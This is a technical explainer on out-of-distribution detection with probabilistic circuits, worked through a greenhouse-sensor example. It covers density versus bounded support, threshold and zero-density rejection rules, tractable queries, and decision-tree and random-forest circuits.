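# Out-of-distribution detection with probabilistic circuits and models of bounded support

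## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what is a probabilistic circuit?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input could have come from the distribution that produced a model's training data. Suppose a grower logs the air temperature in a greenhouse for a year, and every reading falls between 18 and 27 °C. An engineer trains a model on the log to set the heating. One morning the sensor returns 61 °C. The sensor may have failed or the greenhouse may be on fire, but either way the model will still output a heating level that nothing in the training data supports. A detector should reject the reading before anyone acts on it.

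Inputs that come from the distribution behind the training data are *in-distribution*, and all others are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). An OOD detector has to accept or reject each input after training on in-distribution data alone, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything that might go wrong in a greenhouse. The model that sets the heating usually can't detect OOD inputs itself. Peharz (2026) explains in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* that a neural classifier with the standard training objective estimates only the conditional distribution of the label given the input. It doesn't estimate how common the input is, so it can still give a confident answer to an absurd input. ICLR Blogposts' *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification* presents this overconfidence as a reason to model the joint distribution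 of the data instead.

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) describes where an input came from, which the input alone may not show. For example, a broken sensor stuck at 22 °C produces OOD readings that each look normal. Detectors therefore need a proxy that they can compute from the input. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out that there is no universal mathematical definition of an OOD input, and that many methods implicitly assume their own. They count a point as OOD if it is unlikely under the data distribution or lies outside its support.

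### Density and support

The *density* p(x) is probability per unit of volume at the point x. For a temperature, the probability of a reading within a narrow interval of width h around x is roughly p(x) × h. A density is not a probability and can exceed 1. *Probabilistic Circuits* (Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, 2020) gives the example of a Gaussian (the bell curve) with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, whose density at 1.1 is about 2.4. Density also depends on the units. Converting the greenhouse log from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides every density by 1.8, though nothing about the greenhouse has changed. For a discrete variable, such as whether a vent is open, the density at a point is the probability of that point.

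The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs with density above zero. (Strictly, it is the closure of that set, which adds the boundary points, but this rarely matters in practice.) A support is *bounded* if it fits inside a finite box. The uniform distribution between 18 and 27 °C has bounded support, and its density at 61 °C is exactly zero. A distribution has *full support* if its density is above zero at every possible input, as a Gaussian's is. A Gaussian fitted to the greenhouse temperatures, with mean 22.5 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, has a density of about 7 × 10⁻⁸² at 61 °C, which is tiny but above zero. Many distributions have neither bounded nor full support. For example, an exponential distribution of waiting times covers every wait from zero upwards but no negative ones.

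Some authors write "finite support" when they mean bounded support, and *Probabilistic Circuits*, a documentation page for the probabilistic-model software library, uses "infinite support" for distributions like the Gaussian. Strictly, a finite support has finitely many points, such as the six outcomes of a die roll, while a bounded support can have infinitely many, such as the interval from 18 to 27 °C.

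A bounded support can also have gaps between its minimum and maximum. Suppose the grower keeps the greenhouse at 18 to 21 °C in winter and 24 to 27 °C in summer, and the log contains nothing in between. A reading of 22.5 °C is then outside the support, but a simple range check would accept it. With several variables, the gaps can matter more than the outer bounds, because each value may be ordinary on its own while the combination never occurs.

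### Two rules for rejecting an input

Given a learned density p, a detector can reject x if p(x) < t for some threshold t > 0, or it can reject x only if p(x) = 0. These rules correspond to the two kinds of OOD point that D'Angelo and Henning describe, those with low density and those outside the support, except that the detector has to use the model's density instead of the true one. For example, if the grower's log happens to stop at 27.0 °C and the model's support stops there too, the detector rejects a normal reading of 27.3 °C.

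On a single model, the zero rule can only reject a subset of the inputs that the threshold rule rejects, because a density of zero is below every positive threshold. It therefore never raises more false alarms or catches more OOD inputs than the threshold rule. On a Gaussian, the zero rule rejects nothing, except when a density is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The interesting comparison is therefore between a model built to have zeros in the right places and a model with full support and a well-chosen threshold.

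The natural way to choose the threshold t is to set aside some in-distribution data, compute its densities and put t at, say, the value that 5% of them fall below. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) observe in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that detectors based on a single likelihood score generally need a reference sample of this kind, which can come from held-out data or from data simulated by the model. The zero rule avoids this work because it has no threshold to choose, but an engineer who finds that it rejects too much can't make it less strict without changing the model.

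### Counting the errors

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector rejects, and the *detection rate* is the share of OOD inputs that it rejects. A detection rate is only informative alongside the false-alarm rate, because a detector that rejects every input scores 100% on both. Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work. At a rate of 1% and 10,000 readings a day, someone has to investigate about 100 false alarms a day.

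Raising t can increase both rates but never lowers either. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible t. The area under the curve, the *AUROC*, summarizes this trade-off in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a lower density than a randomly chosen in-distribution input, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random ranking gives 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that the model tends to give OOD inputs higher densities than in-distribution inputs.

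AUROC averages over thresholds nobody would use, including ones that reject half of all ordinary data. It also suits the zero rule poorly, because that rule gives only one point on the plot, with false-alarm rate F and detection rate D. Joining that point to the corners with straight lines gives an area of (1 + D − F)/2, so a zero rule with 2% false alarms and 80% detection would get 0.89. It's better to report the two rates themselves.

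All of this assumes that the detector checks one input at a time, but it could check a batch instead. Bhumika K and colleagues treat a batch of inputs as independent draws from an unknown distribution Q and test, at a chosen significance level, whether Q equals P, the distribution that the trained model represents. If the test rejects P = Q, the whole batch counts as OOD. They contrast this with Membership Circuits, another method from 2026, which tests single inputs using p-values (the probability that in-distribution data would give a result at least as extreme).

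Rates from the two settings are not comparable. In the batch setting, the false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution *batches* that the detector rejects. Suppose a single-input rule has a 1% false-alarm rate, and a detector rejects a batch of 100 independent readings if any of them fails that rule. The chance of rejecting an in-distribution batch is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But a batch can also reveal problems that no single input could. For example, 500 identical readings of 22 °C suggest a stuck sensor, even though any one of them would look normal to the grower.

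### What a circuit consists of

Both rules need a model that returns p(x), such as a *probabilistic circuit*. According to Peharz, the earliest models of this kind were probably Adnan Darwiche's arithmetic circuits, from the early 2000s. Hoifung Poon and Pedro Domingos introduced sum-product networks in 2011. In 2020, Choi and colleagues combined both with several other models in one framework, under the name "probabilistic circuits".

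A circuit is a directed graph without cycles, made of three kinds of node. Numbers flow from the inputs to a single output node, the root. Each node computes a distribution over some subset of the variables, called its *scope*.

- A *leaf* holds a simple distribution f, usually over one variable, and outputs its density: N(x) = f(x).
- A *product node* multiplies the outputs of its children: N(x) = N₁(x) × N₂(x) × … × Nₖ(x). It treats the variables under one child as independent of the variables under another.
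- A *sum node* takes a weighted average: N(x) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + wₖNₖ(x), where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. It represents a mixture, in which each child describes one sub-population and its weight gives that sub-population's share.

Choi and colleagues illustrate the sum node with two Gaussians, weighted 0.8 and 0.2. At x = 1 the Gaussians have densities of about 0.06 and 0.21, so the node outputs about 0.09. This model is already a complete circuit. As Peharz notes, any Gaussian mixture is a circuit with a single sum node over Gaussian leaves. A circuit therefore doesn't necessarily have bounded support. One with Gaussian leaves has full support, so the zero rule is as useless on it as on a single Gaussian.

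Arbitrary graphs of sums and products don't guarantee much. The useful guarantees come from three conditions on the structure.

A circuit is *smooth* if the children of every sum node all have the same scope. Suppose a sum node breaks this rule by averaging a distribution over H alone and a distribution over V alone, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, where H and V are yes-or-no variables. Its outputs for the four combinations of H and V add up to 2 instead of 1, because each distribution is counted twice. With continuous variables, the total would be infinite.

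A circuit is *decomposable* if the children of every product node have scopes with no variable in common. If a product node multiplies a leaf that gives 0.9 and 0.1 to the two values of H by a copy of itself, the outputs are 0.81 and 0.01, which add up to 0.82 instead of 1. Decomposability prevents this, because a product of distributions over separate variables is itself a distribution.

Peharz proves that in a circuit with both properties every node computes a proper distribution over its scope. The proof starts at the leaves, whose densities integrate to 1 by assumption, and works upwards. The children of a product node share no variables, so the integral of their product is the product of their integrals, and 1 × 1 = 1. At a sum node, the integral of the weighted average is the weighted average of the integrals, which is 1 because the weights add up to 1. Peharz uses the same splitting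 to show that the circuit can *marginalise*, or integrate out, any set of variables exactly, in time proportional to its number of edges, as long as the leaves can do the same. A computation is called *tractable* for these models if it gives an exact answer in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. Normalizing flows, which reshape a simple distribution through a chain of invertible functions, also compute exact densities, but they generally cannot compute marginals.

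A circuit is *deterministic* if, for any complete input, at most one child of each sum node has a positive output, so the regions where the children have positive density don't overlap. This property makes it possible to find the most probable input exactly by replacing each sum with a maximum. A deterministic circuit can still have unbounded support. In an example from probabilistic-model, a sum node combines one Gaussian cut off above 0.5 with another cut off below 0.5. The two pieces don't overlap, so the circuit is deterministic, but together they cover the entire number line.

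Requiring determinism can also make a circuit exponentially larger. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* (Leland and Choi, 2025) constructs distributions over an n × n grid of binary variables that a decomposable circuit can represent with a size proportional to n². It proves that a circuit that is both decomposable and deterministic needs a size exponential in n, even to approximate these distributions within a total variation distance of just under 1/16, which means that the exact and approximate probabilities of any event differ by less than 1/16. The proof does not establish whether real sensor data resembles these distributions.

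### A four-leaf circuit, worked by hand

In the greenhouse example, suppose each reading includes whether the heater is on and whether the vent is open. An interlock keeps the vent shut while the heater runs. The circuit has a sum node at the root with weights 0.6 and 0.4, two product nodes under it, and two leaves under each product node.

The first product covers the times when the heater is off. Its heater leaf gives probability 1 to "off" and 0 to "on", and its vent leaf gives 0.9 to "open" and 0.1 to "shut". The second product covers the times when the heater is on. Its heater leaf gives 1 to "on" and 0 to "off", and its vent leaf gives 0 to "open" and 1 to "shut".

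Evaluating the input "heater off, vent shut" starts at the leaves. Those under the first product output 1 and 0.1, and those under the second output 0 and 1. The products are therefore 0.1 and 0, and the root outputs 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The same steps give the outputs for the other three inputs.

| Heater | Vent | First product | Second product | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | open | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
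| off | shut | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| on | shut | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| on | open | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The root's outputs add up to 1, as they should. The circuit is smooth, because both products cover both variables, and decomposable, because each product multiplies a heater leaf by a vent leaf. It is also deterministic, because no row has two products above zero. Heater and vent are independent within each product, but not in the circuit as a whole. The heater is off 60% of the time and the vent is open 54% of the time, so if they were independent, "off and open" would have a probability of about 32%. The circuit gives it 54%.

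If the circuit describes the healthy greenhouse correctly, the threshold rule with t = 0.1 rejects the second and fourth rows, with a false-alarm rate of 6%, while the zero rule rejects only the fourth row and raises no false alarms. If the interlock breaks and the heater runs with the vent open, both rules catch it.

If the vent motor instead jams shut, the heater still runs 40% of the time, so the readings are "off, shut" with probability 0.6 and "on, shut" with probability 0.4. The threshold rule detects 60% of these readings, and the AUROC of the density is about 0.88. The zero rule detects none, because the healthy greenhouse can also produce both combinations.

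A batch of readings would be enough to tell the two greenhouses apart. Among 20 readings from the jammed greenhouse, about 12 will have the heater off, and the vent will be shut in all 12. In the healthy greenhouse, the chance of that is 0.1¹², or one in a trillion, if the readings are independent. Readings taken a minute apart are not independent, so the true chance would be much higher.

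## Which questions about an unusual input can a circuit answer exactly?

The greenhouse circuit has so far computed only the probability of a complete input. Detectors often need other quantities, since a sensor may have dropped out or the grower may want to know which reading set off an alarm. Each question put to the circuit is a *query*. Choi and colleagues define tractability separately for each class of queries, because a model can be tractable for one class but not another. For example, a Bayesian network, which describes variables by a graph of their direct dependencies, gives the probability of a complete input in time linear in the number of variables. If some values are missing, computing the probability of the rest is #P-complete. This makes it one of the hardest counting problems, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

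A smooth, decomposable circuit can answer every query in the table exactly if its leaves can compute the answers for their own variables. A *pass* is one evaluation of the circuit from the leaves to the root, and it takes time proportional to the number of edges. Only the leaf outputs depend on the query, and the circuit always combines them with the same sums and products.

| Query | Output of each leaf | Passes | Structural condition |
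|---|---|---|---|
| Density of a complete input | Density at the observed value | 1 | None to evaluate; smooth and decomposable to guarantee a proper density |
| Marginal density, with some features missing | Density at the observed value, or 1 if the feature is missing | 1 | Smooth and decomposable |
| Probability of a box of values | Probability of the variable's interval | 1 | Smooth and decomposable |
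| Conditional density of one feature given others | As for marginals | 2 | Smooth and decomposable |
| Mean of one feature | Mean for that feature, 1 for the others | 1 | Smooth and decomposable |
| Variance of one feature | As for the mean, then again with the mean of the square | 2 | Smooth and decomposable |

Suppose the engineer adds a temperature leaf to each product node of the greenhouse circuit. Each leaf is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the mean is 24 °C when the heater is off and 20 °C when it is on. As before, the heater is off in 60% of readings, and the vent is open in 90% of those and never open when the heater is on.

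The sensors report "heater off, vent open, 20 °C". Each value is common on its own, but the greenhouse is rarely that cold with the heater off. The leaves under the heater-off product output 1, 0.9 and 0.000134, so the product is 0.00012. The heater-on product is zero, so the root outputs 0.6 × 0.00012, or about 0.000072. At 24 °C it would output 0.22, about 3,000 times as much.

Some detectors need only this query. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) fits a circuit to a language model's internal activations and uses the joint log-density directly as the anomaly score.

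Working with logarithms also avoids underflow, where a product of many small numbers falls below the smallest positive number a computer can represent. Leslin, Trapp and Andraud (2025), in *Hardware-efficient tractable probabilistic inference for TinyML Neurosymbolic AI applications*, describe this problem on small devices that compute with 16 or 32 bits. An intermediate value rounds to zero, every product above it becomes zero too, and the root may output zero for a possible input. For deterministic circuits, they replace each parameter with its n-th root and raise the final output to the n-th power. This works because only one path through a deterministic circuit is active for a complete input, so the output is a single product, and the root of a product is the product of the roots.

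### When a feature is missing

Now suppose the heater's status line goes dead, and the other two sensors report a shut vent and 20 °C. The detector needs the *marginal* density of those two readings, which is the joint density added up over both states of the heater. It can get this in one pass by setting every heater leaf to 1 and leaving the rest of the computation unchanged:

- heater-off product: 1 × 0.1 × 0.000134 = 0.0000134
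- heater-on product: 1 × 1 × 0.399 = 0.399
- root: 0.6 × 0.0000134 + 0.4 × 0.399 ≈ 0.16

The 1 is the total probability of the leaf's distribution, and the sums and products above it pass that total upwards correctly for the reason given in Peharz's proof. *Lossless Compression with Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) uses the same procedure as a subroutine. When many features are missing, the procedure takes far fewer passes than adding up the complete inputs. With 20 missing yes-or-no features, it takes one pass instead of about a million.

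The usual alternative is to guess the missing value, but a wrong guess can greatly distort the density. If the engineer fills in "off" because the heater is usually off, the density is 0.000008, about 20,000 times lower than the marginal. The detector would then raise an alarm about an ordinary cold morning with the heater running.

The marginal needs its own threshold, because densities over two features and over three features are not on the same scale. An engineer can choose this threshold by computing the same marginal on held-out data, but has to do this for every pattern of missing sensors that might occur.

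Choi and colleagues prove that a circuit's structure gives correct marginals in a single pass for every choice of parameters if and only if it is smooth and decomposable. If a sum node isn't smooth, one of its branches may leave out a discrete variable. That branch should then count once for each value of the variable, but the pass counts it only once, so the answer can be too low. An algorithm can repair such a circuit in polynomial time, but the repaired circuit may have an infinite total if it has continuous variables of unbounded support.

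Marginalizing can also remove a circuit's determinism, according to probabilistic-model's *Queries*. In the example above, both products are positive once the heater's leaves output 1, so replacing the sum with a maximum might not find the most probable combination of vent and temperature.

### Boxes, conditionals and moments

A density of 0.000072 is hard to interpret, partly because it depends on the units. The probability of a range is easier to interpret. For example, the circuit can compute the probability that the heater is off and the temperature is between 19 and 21 °C. The heater-off temperature leaf outputs the probability of that interval, 0.00135, and the vent leaves output 1 because the query allows any vent position. The root outputs 0.6 × 0.00135 = 0.00081, or about 8 readings in 10,000.

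The region has to be a *box*, meaning that each variable must fall within its own interval. The probabilities of boxes that don't overlap can be added, so the circuit can also handle "below 15 °C or above 30 °C". *Probabilistic Circuits for Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Broadrick, Cao and colleagues, 2024) shows that replacing each leaf density with its cumulative function produces a circuit of the same size for the probability that every variable is at or below a given value. Computing the probability of a general box from that circuit would require evaluating up to 2ⁿ corners for n variables, whereas putting the intervals into the leaves takes one pass.

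Models that can't do this can fall back on sampling. In an example from probabilistic-model with two independent standard Gaussians, the exact probability of a box is 0.0828, and an estimate from 10,000 samples is 0.0817. That's close enough for most purposes, but the relative error is typically larger for rare events. For the 8-in-10,000 event in the greenhouse, a sample of the same size would typically contain between 5 and 11 hits.

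A conditional density is a ratio of two marginals. The density of 20 °C given "heater off, vent open" is 0.000072 / 0.54, or about 0.00013. The ratio is undefined if the conditioning event has probability zero, as "heater on, vent open" does.

The circuit computes moments from averages that the leaves output. The mean temperature is 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 20 = 22.4 °C, and another pass using the mean of the squared temperature gives a standard deviation of 2.2 °C. Conditional moments are often more useful to the grower. With the heater off and the vent open, the conditional mean is 24 °C and the standard deviation is 1 °C, so the reading of 20 °C is four standard deviations below the mean.

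### Finding the feature that makes an input unusual

If the readings from a greenhouse's 30 sensors looked unusual, the grower would want to know which sensors to check. In *Mining Outlying Aspects on Numeric Data*, Duan, Tang and colleagues posed the general problem of finding the smallest set of features in which a given object's density ranks lowest relative to the rest of the data. With n features there are 2ⁿ − 1 sets to consider, which is more than a billion for 30 features. Lüdtke, Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt (2022) point out in *Outlier Explanation via Sum-Product Networks* that earlier methods also had to fit a density estimator to every set they tried. Their own method trains one circuit and scores each set with a single marginal pass. The computation each pass takes doesn't depend on the number of features in the set or the amount of training data.

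The standard search starts with the single features of lowest density and adds others one at a time. This can miss a set of features that look ordinary separately but are unusual together. Lüdtke and colleagues propose *backward elimination*, which starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal leaves the lowest density. For n features, it scores fewer than n² sets, which is fewer than 900 for 30 features.

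For example, given "heater off, vent open, 20 °C", dropping the temperature would leave a density of 0.54, dropping the vent 0.000080, and dropping the heater 0.000072. The algorithm drops the heater, which doesn't change the density because an open vent already implies that the heater is off. The open vent has a probability of 0.54 and 20 °C has a density of 0.16. Neither is unusual on its own, so the problem is their combination.

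The size of the set has to be chosen carefully because densities usually shrink as the number of features grows. Lüdtke and colleagues look for a sharp drop, or *elbow*, in the log-density. In the greenhouse example, the natural logarithm of the density falls from −1.8 for one feature to −9.5 for two and stays there for three, so the explanation has two features. This takes less computation than comparing each score with the scores of the whole training set, but the result depends on the units, which isn't true of Duan and colleagues' ranks. Switching to Fahrenheit lowers the density of every set that includes temperature and doesn't affect the others, which could change the order in which the algorithm drops features.

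Lüdtke and colleagues apply their method to a dataset of cell nuclei from breast tissue, where the outliers are malignant cases. The method traces one outlier to unusual texture and another to unusual shape. They report that its explanations are more accurate than those of earlier search-based and deep-learning methods. They use the circuit only to explain outliers, so these results don't show how well the circuit detects them.

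An unusual combination of readings doesn't show which one is wrong, but conditional probabilities can help. Given the other two readings in each case, the probability that the heater is off is 1, the probability that the vent is open is 0.9, and the probability of a temperature of 20 °C or less is 0.00003. The temperature reading is inconsistent with the other two, which are consistent with each other, so the grower should check the thermometer first. This works less well without the vent reading. The probability that the heater is off given 20 °C is 0.0005, and the probability of 20 °C or less given that the heater is off is still 0.00003. Both are tiny, so either sensor could be at fault, or both could be working and someone has left the door open.

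### What other density models can compute

A *variational autoencoder* generates data by drawing hidden variables from a simple distribution and feeding them through a neural network. The density of an input is an integral that averages over every setting of the hidden variables. This integral generally has no closed form, so the model uses a lower bound on the log-density instead. A low score from this bound can mean either that the density is low or that the bound is loose.

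A normalizing flow computes the exact density of a complete input. It maps the input back to its simple base distribution, evaluates the density there and corrects for how much the mapping stretches or shrinks volume. If features are missing, computing the density of the rest requires integrating this expression over all the values the missing features could have taken. A grid of 100 values is usually enough for one missing feature, but with ten missing features, a grid with 100 values per feature needs 100¹⁰ evaluations.

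The Gaussian mixture is a much stronger competitor. Deleting a feature's entries from each component's mean and covariance matrix marginalizes that feature out. Conditionals are also exact, and each component takes time at most cubic in the number of features. Box probabilities are easy to compute if the features are independent within each component, but otherwise they generally require numerical integration.

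Gaussian mixtures also give exact marginals and conditionals, so a better reason to prefer a deep circuit is compactness. If a product node multiplies ten sum nodes, each with two leaves, the circuit has 20 leaves but represents a mixture of 1,024 components. Circuits can also mix discrete and continuous features, as in the greenhouse example.

### The limits of "exact"

A circuit's answer is exact for the learned model, which may fit the data badly. Suppose the circuit uses a standard deviation of 1 °C for the temperature with the heater off, but the true value is 2 °C. Readings of 20 °C or less would then make up 2.3% of heater-off readings. The circuit's figure of 0.003% would still be exact for its model, but too low by a factor of about 700.

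ICLR Blogposts points out that conditionals are especially at risk of being inaccurate, because training usually maximizes only the joint likelihood. It describes a check in which the circuit computes, for each held-out reading, the conditional probability of a value at or below the one observed. If the conditionals are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the greenhouse, 2.3% of the probabilities for heater-off readings would fall below 0.00003, which would expose the error quickly. But the check only covers regions with held-out data, and a detector also relies on the density elsewhere.

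The other limit is that some useful questions are not in the table. For example, an engineer might want to know the probability that the model would produce an input with a lower density than x, which would put every score on a common scale from 0 to 1. Computing this probability requires integrating the density over all inputs less dense than x, and that region generally isn't a box. With two independent standard Gaussians, the points less dense than (2, 0) lie outside a circle of radius 2, and their total probability is 13.5%. A box query can give the probability outside the square that encloses the circle, but that is only 8.9%. The circle has a simple formula, but in a circuit with many sum nodes, the boundary depends on all the variables together, so no set of separate conditions on the leaves can describe it.

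Even the average log-density under the model is harder to compute than a moment. Vergari, Choi and colleagues prove in *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* that turning the logarithm of a circuit into another smooth, decomposable circuit is #P-hard in general, but takes linear time if the original circuit is also deterministic.

The engineer can still use sampling to estimate the probability that an input drawn from the circuit has a lower density than x. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) notes that smooth, decomposable circuits allow exact sampling. Starting at the root, the sampler picks one child of each sum node at random according to the weights, follows every child of each product node, and draws a value from each leaf it reaches. The estimate is the share of samples with a lower density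 than x. This share is approximate even though the circuit computes each sample's density exactly. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 samples has about a 37% chance of containing no input with a lower density than x.

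## How can a circuit give an input a probability of exactly zero?

A circuit only adds and multiplies numbers that are zero or positive, so nothing in it can cancel out. A product is positive exactly when all its factors are positive. A weighted sum is positive exactly when at least one child with a positive weight has a positive output. These two facts fix the support of every node, starting from the leaves (and ignoring boundary points):

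- The support of a leaf is the set of values where its density is above zero.
- The support of a product node is the *Cartesian product* of its children's supports, meaning every combination that takes one element from each.
- The support of a sum node is the union of the supports of its children, leaving out any child with weight zero.

The product rule relies on decomposability, because the children can vary freely only if they share no variables. The sum rule relies on smoothness, because a union makes sense only if all the sets contain inputs over the same variables.

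Suppose the engineer replaces the Gaussian temperature leaves in the greenhouse circuit with leaves that are positive only on an interval, from 21 to 27 °C when the heater is off and from 17 to 23 °C when it is on. The first product node then has the support {off} × {open, shut} × [21, 27], and the second has {on} × {shut} × [17, 23]. Each is a box, and the support of the whole circuit is the union of the two. The reading "heater off, vent open, 20 °C" had a density of 0.000072 with Gaussian leaves. Its density is now exactly zero, because 20 °C is below the first box's temperature range and the second box includes only readings with the heater on and the vent shut.

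A single upward pass determines whether an input is in the support. Each leaf outputs 1 if the value it receives is in its support and 0 otherwise. A product node outputs 1 if all its children do, and a sum node outputs 1 if any child with a positive weight does. For the reading above, the leaves output 1, 1 and 0 under the first product and 0, 0 and 1 under the second, so both products and the root output 0. This pass treats product nodes as AND gates and sum nodes as OR gates, a correspondence that Leland and Choi describe. It doesn't require listing the circuit's boxes, which can far outnumber its nodes.

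As with marginals, the leaves of a missing feature output 1. The pass then determines whether *any* value of the missing feature would put the input in the support. If the heater line is dead, a shut vent at 20 °C is possible, because the heater could be on. An open vent at 20 °C is impossible whether the heater is on or off, so the detector can reject it without knowing the heater's state.

Boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so they fit some shapes poorly. Suppose two thermometers always agree, so their readings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, lie on the diagonal of a square. If k equal boxes cover the diagonal, their total area is k × (1/k)², or 1/k. With ten boxes, the detector would accept 10% of the square, although the data occupy only a line. Halving this area takes twice as many boxes.

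### Leaves with and without limits

If every leaf is Gaussian, no arrangement of sums and products can produce a zero. Each leaf is positive on the whole number line, so every product of leaves is positive. The weights of a sum node add to 1, so at least one of them is positive, and the weighted average of positive outputs is positive. The same argument applies at every node up to the root, so the circuit has full support. Adding layers or components can lower the density at 61 °C but can't make it zero.

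The choice of leaf distribution therefore matters more than the depth of the circuit. The common families sort as follows.

| Leaf distribution | Support | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | One interval | Yes |
| Histogram | The bins with positive probability, possibly with gaps | Yes |
| Piecewise polynomial or spline on a finite range | The parts of the range where the curve is above zero | Yes |
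| Gaussian truncated on both sides | One interval | Yes |
| Categorical, with finitely many values | The values with positive probability | Yes |
| Gaussian truncated on one side | A half-line | No |
| Exponential, gamma | Zero upwards | No |
| Gaussian, Laplace, Student's t | The whole number line | No |

A truncated Gaussian has zero density outside its limits. Inside them, its density is the original Gaussian's density divided by the probability that the original gives to the range between the limits. If the engineer truncates the heater-off leaf, with mean 24 °C and standard deviation 1 °C, to the range from 21 to 27 °C, that probability is 0.997. The density at 24 °C rises from 0.399 to 0.400, while the density at 20 °C drops to zero. The scores of ordinary readings hardly change, but the zero rule can now reject a reading of 20 °C.

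Circuits can also mix the two kinds of leaf. The version with Gaussian temperatures still gives zero to "heater on, vent open" at every temperature, because the zeros come from the heater and vent leaves. But with the heater off, it gives every temperature a positive density.

### False zeros from rounding

The smallest positive number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can represent is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. In the Gaussian version of the circuit, the density of "heater off, vent shut, 61 °C" is about 10⁻²⁹⁹, which the computer can store. At 65 °C, it is about 10⁻³⁶⁷, which rounds to zero. With 32-bit arithmetic, the density of a Gaussian leaf rounds to zero about 14 standard deviations from the mean, so the heater-off leaf would already output zero at 39 °C.

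Rejecting 65 °C is the right decision, even if it happens by accident, but underflow can also affect ordinary inputs. If an input has 500 independent features, each with a typical density of 0.2, the product is about 10⁻³⁵⁰, which also rounds to zero. *Joints in Random Forests* (Correia, Peharz and de Campos) plots natural log-densities of roughly −900 to −700 for real images with 784 pixels, and any below about −745 would round to zero if the density were stored as a 64-bit number.

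Computing with logarithms from the leaves upwards distinguishes a true zero from a density so small that it would be rounded to zero. The logarithm of a true zero is minus infinity, while the log-density at 65 °C is about −844, which a computer can store without difficulty. Taking the logarithm only at the root doesn't help, because the rounding has already happened. The membership pass also avoids this problem, since its only values are 0 and 1.

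### Decision trees as circuits

Some of the limits of the interval leaves come from a decision tree. The tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time, for example whether the temperature is below 22.5 °C. These tests divide the space of inputs into *cells*, one for each leaf of the tree, and every input falls into exactly one cell.

Correia and colleagues convert such a tree into a circuit that they call a *generative decision tree*. Each question becomes a sum node, whose weights are the shares of training samples that take each branch. Each leaf becomes a density over all the features and the class. The algorithm fits this density to the samples that reached the leaf and sets it to zero outside the leaf's cell.

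In their example, the first question is whether the feature X₂ exceeds 0.5. Of 100 training samples, 20 do, and these form one cell. A second question, about the binary feature X₁, divides the other 80 into two cells of 40. If the cells have densities p₃, p₁ and p₂ respectively, the circuit computes

p = 0.2 p₃ + 0.8 (0.5 p₁ + 0.5 p₂).

At most one of the three densities is positive at any input, so the circuit is deterministic. It might still have no zeros, because the cells together cover the whole space and each leaf's density can be positive throughout its own cell. A generative decision tree outputs zero only where a leaf's density is zero *inside its own cell*.

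Whether a circuit can give an input a probability of exactly zero depends on its leaves. *Towards Robust Classification with Deep Generative Forests* (2020) uses normal distributions for continuous features and multinomial ones for categorical features. A cell such as X₂ > 0.5 has no upper limit, so the circuit gives a positive density even to X₂ = 1,000,000. A categorical value that never occurs in a cell can get probability zero there, but no continuous value can. *Joints in Random Forests* instead assumes that each continuous feature stays within a bounded range, and its proof that the model converges to the true distribution uses leaves that are uniform over their cells. The resulting support is bounded but fills the entire assumed range, including any gaps in the data.

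A *random forest* combines many decision trees, each trained on its own random sample of the data. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) distinguishes two ways to build a generative forest from generative decision trees. An *ensemble* averages the trees' class predictions and has no single density that a detector could test for zero. A *uniform mixture* joins the trees under a sum node with equal weights, so its support is the union of theirs. An input has density zero only if every tree gives it zero, so adding a tree to the mixture can remove zeros but not create them.

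*Generative Forests* (2023) uses the same name for a model that combines trees differently. It takes one leaf from each tree and samples data from the region where those leaves overlap. With three trees of ten leaves each, a mixture has 30 boxes, while this model can have up to 1,000 overlap regions, so it can divide the space much more finely.

### Choosing the limits in adversarial random forests

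A tree trained to predict a class may ignore dependencies that don't help with the prediction. In *Adversarial Random Forests for Density Estimation and Generative Modeling*, Watson, Kapar and colleagues (2022) instead train a random forest to tell real data from synthetic data. They create the synthetic data by sampling each feature independently, which destroys any dependence between features, so the forest can only succeed by finding those dependencies. They then sample new synthetic data, drawing each feature independently within each leaf, and train a new forest. They repeat this until the forest does no better than guessing, which suggests that the features are roughly independent within each leaf. A product of one-variable distributions is then a reasonable model of each leaf, and modeling the leaves this way turns the forest into a circuit.

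The R package arf implements this method. By default, it uses truncated normal distributions whose limits come from the splits in the tree. Many of those limits are infinite, because a feature gets a finite limit only if the tree splits on it. arf's *Package Vignette* shows a leaf for a dataset of iris flowers in which the petal width has to exceed 2.45 but has no upper limit, and the other three measurements have no limits.

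The user can change this with the `finite_bounds` setting. The default, "no", keeps the infinite limits. "Global" replaces them with the smallest and largest values in the whole training set, and "local" with the smallest and largest values within the leaf. Suppose the grower's log includes the season, with temperatures of 18 to 21 °C in winter and 24 to 27 °C in summer, and a single tree splits only on the season.

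| Setting | Winter leaf | Summer leaf | Density at 61 °C | Density of 19 °C in summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | Unlimited | Unlimited | Positive | Positive |
| "global" | 18 to 27 °C | 18 to 27 °C | Zero | Positive |
| "local" | 18 to 21 °C | 24 to 27 °C | Zero | Zero |

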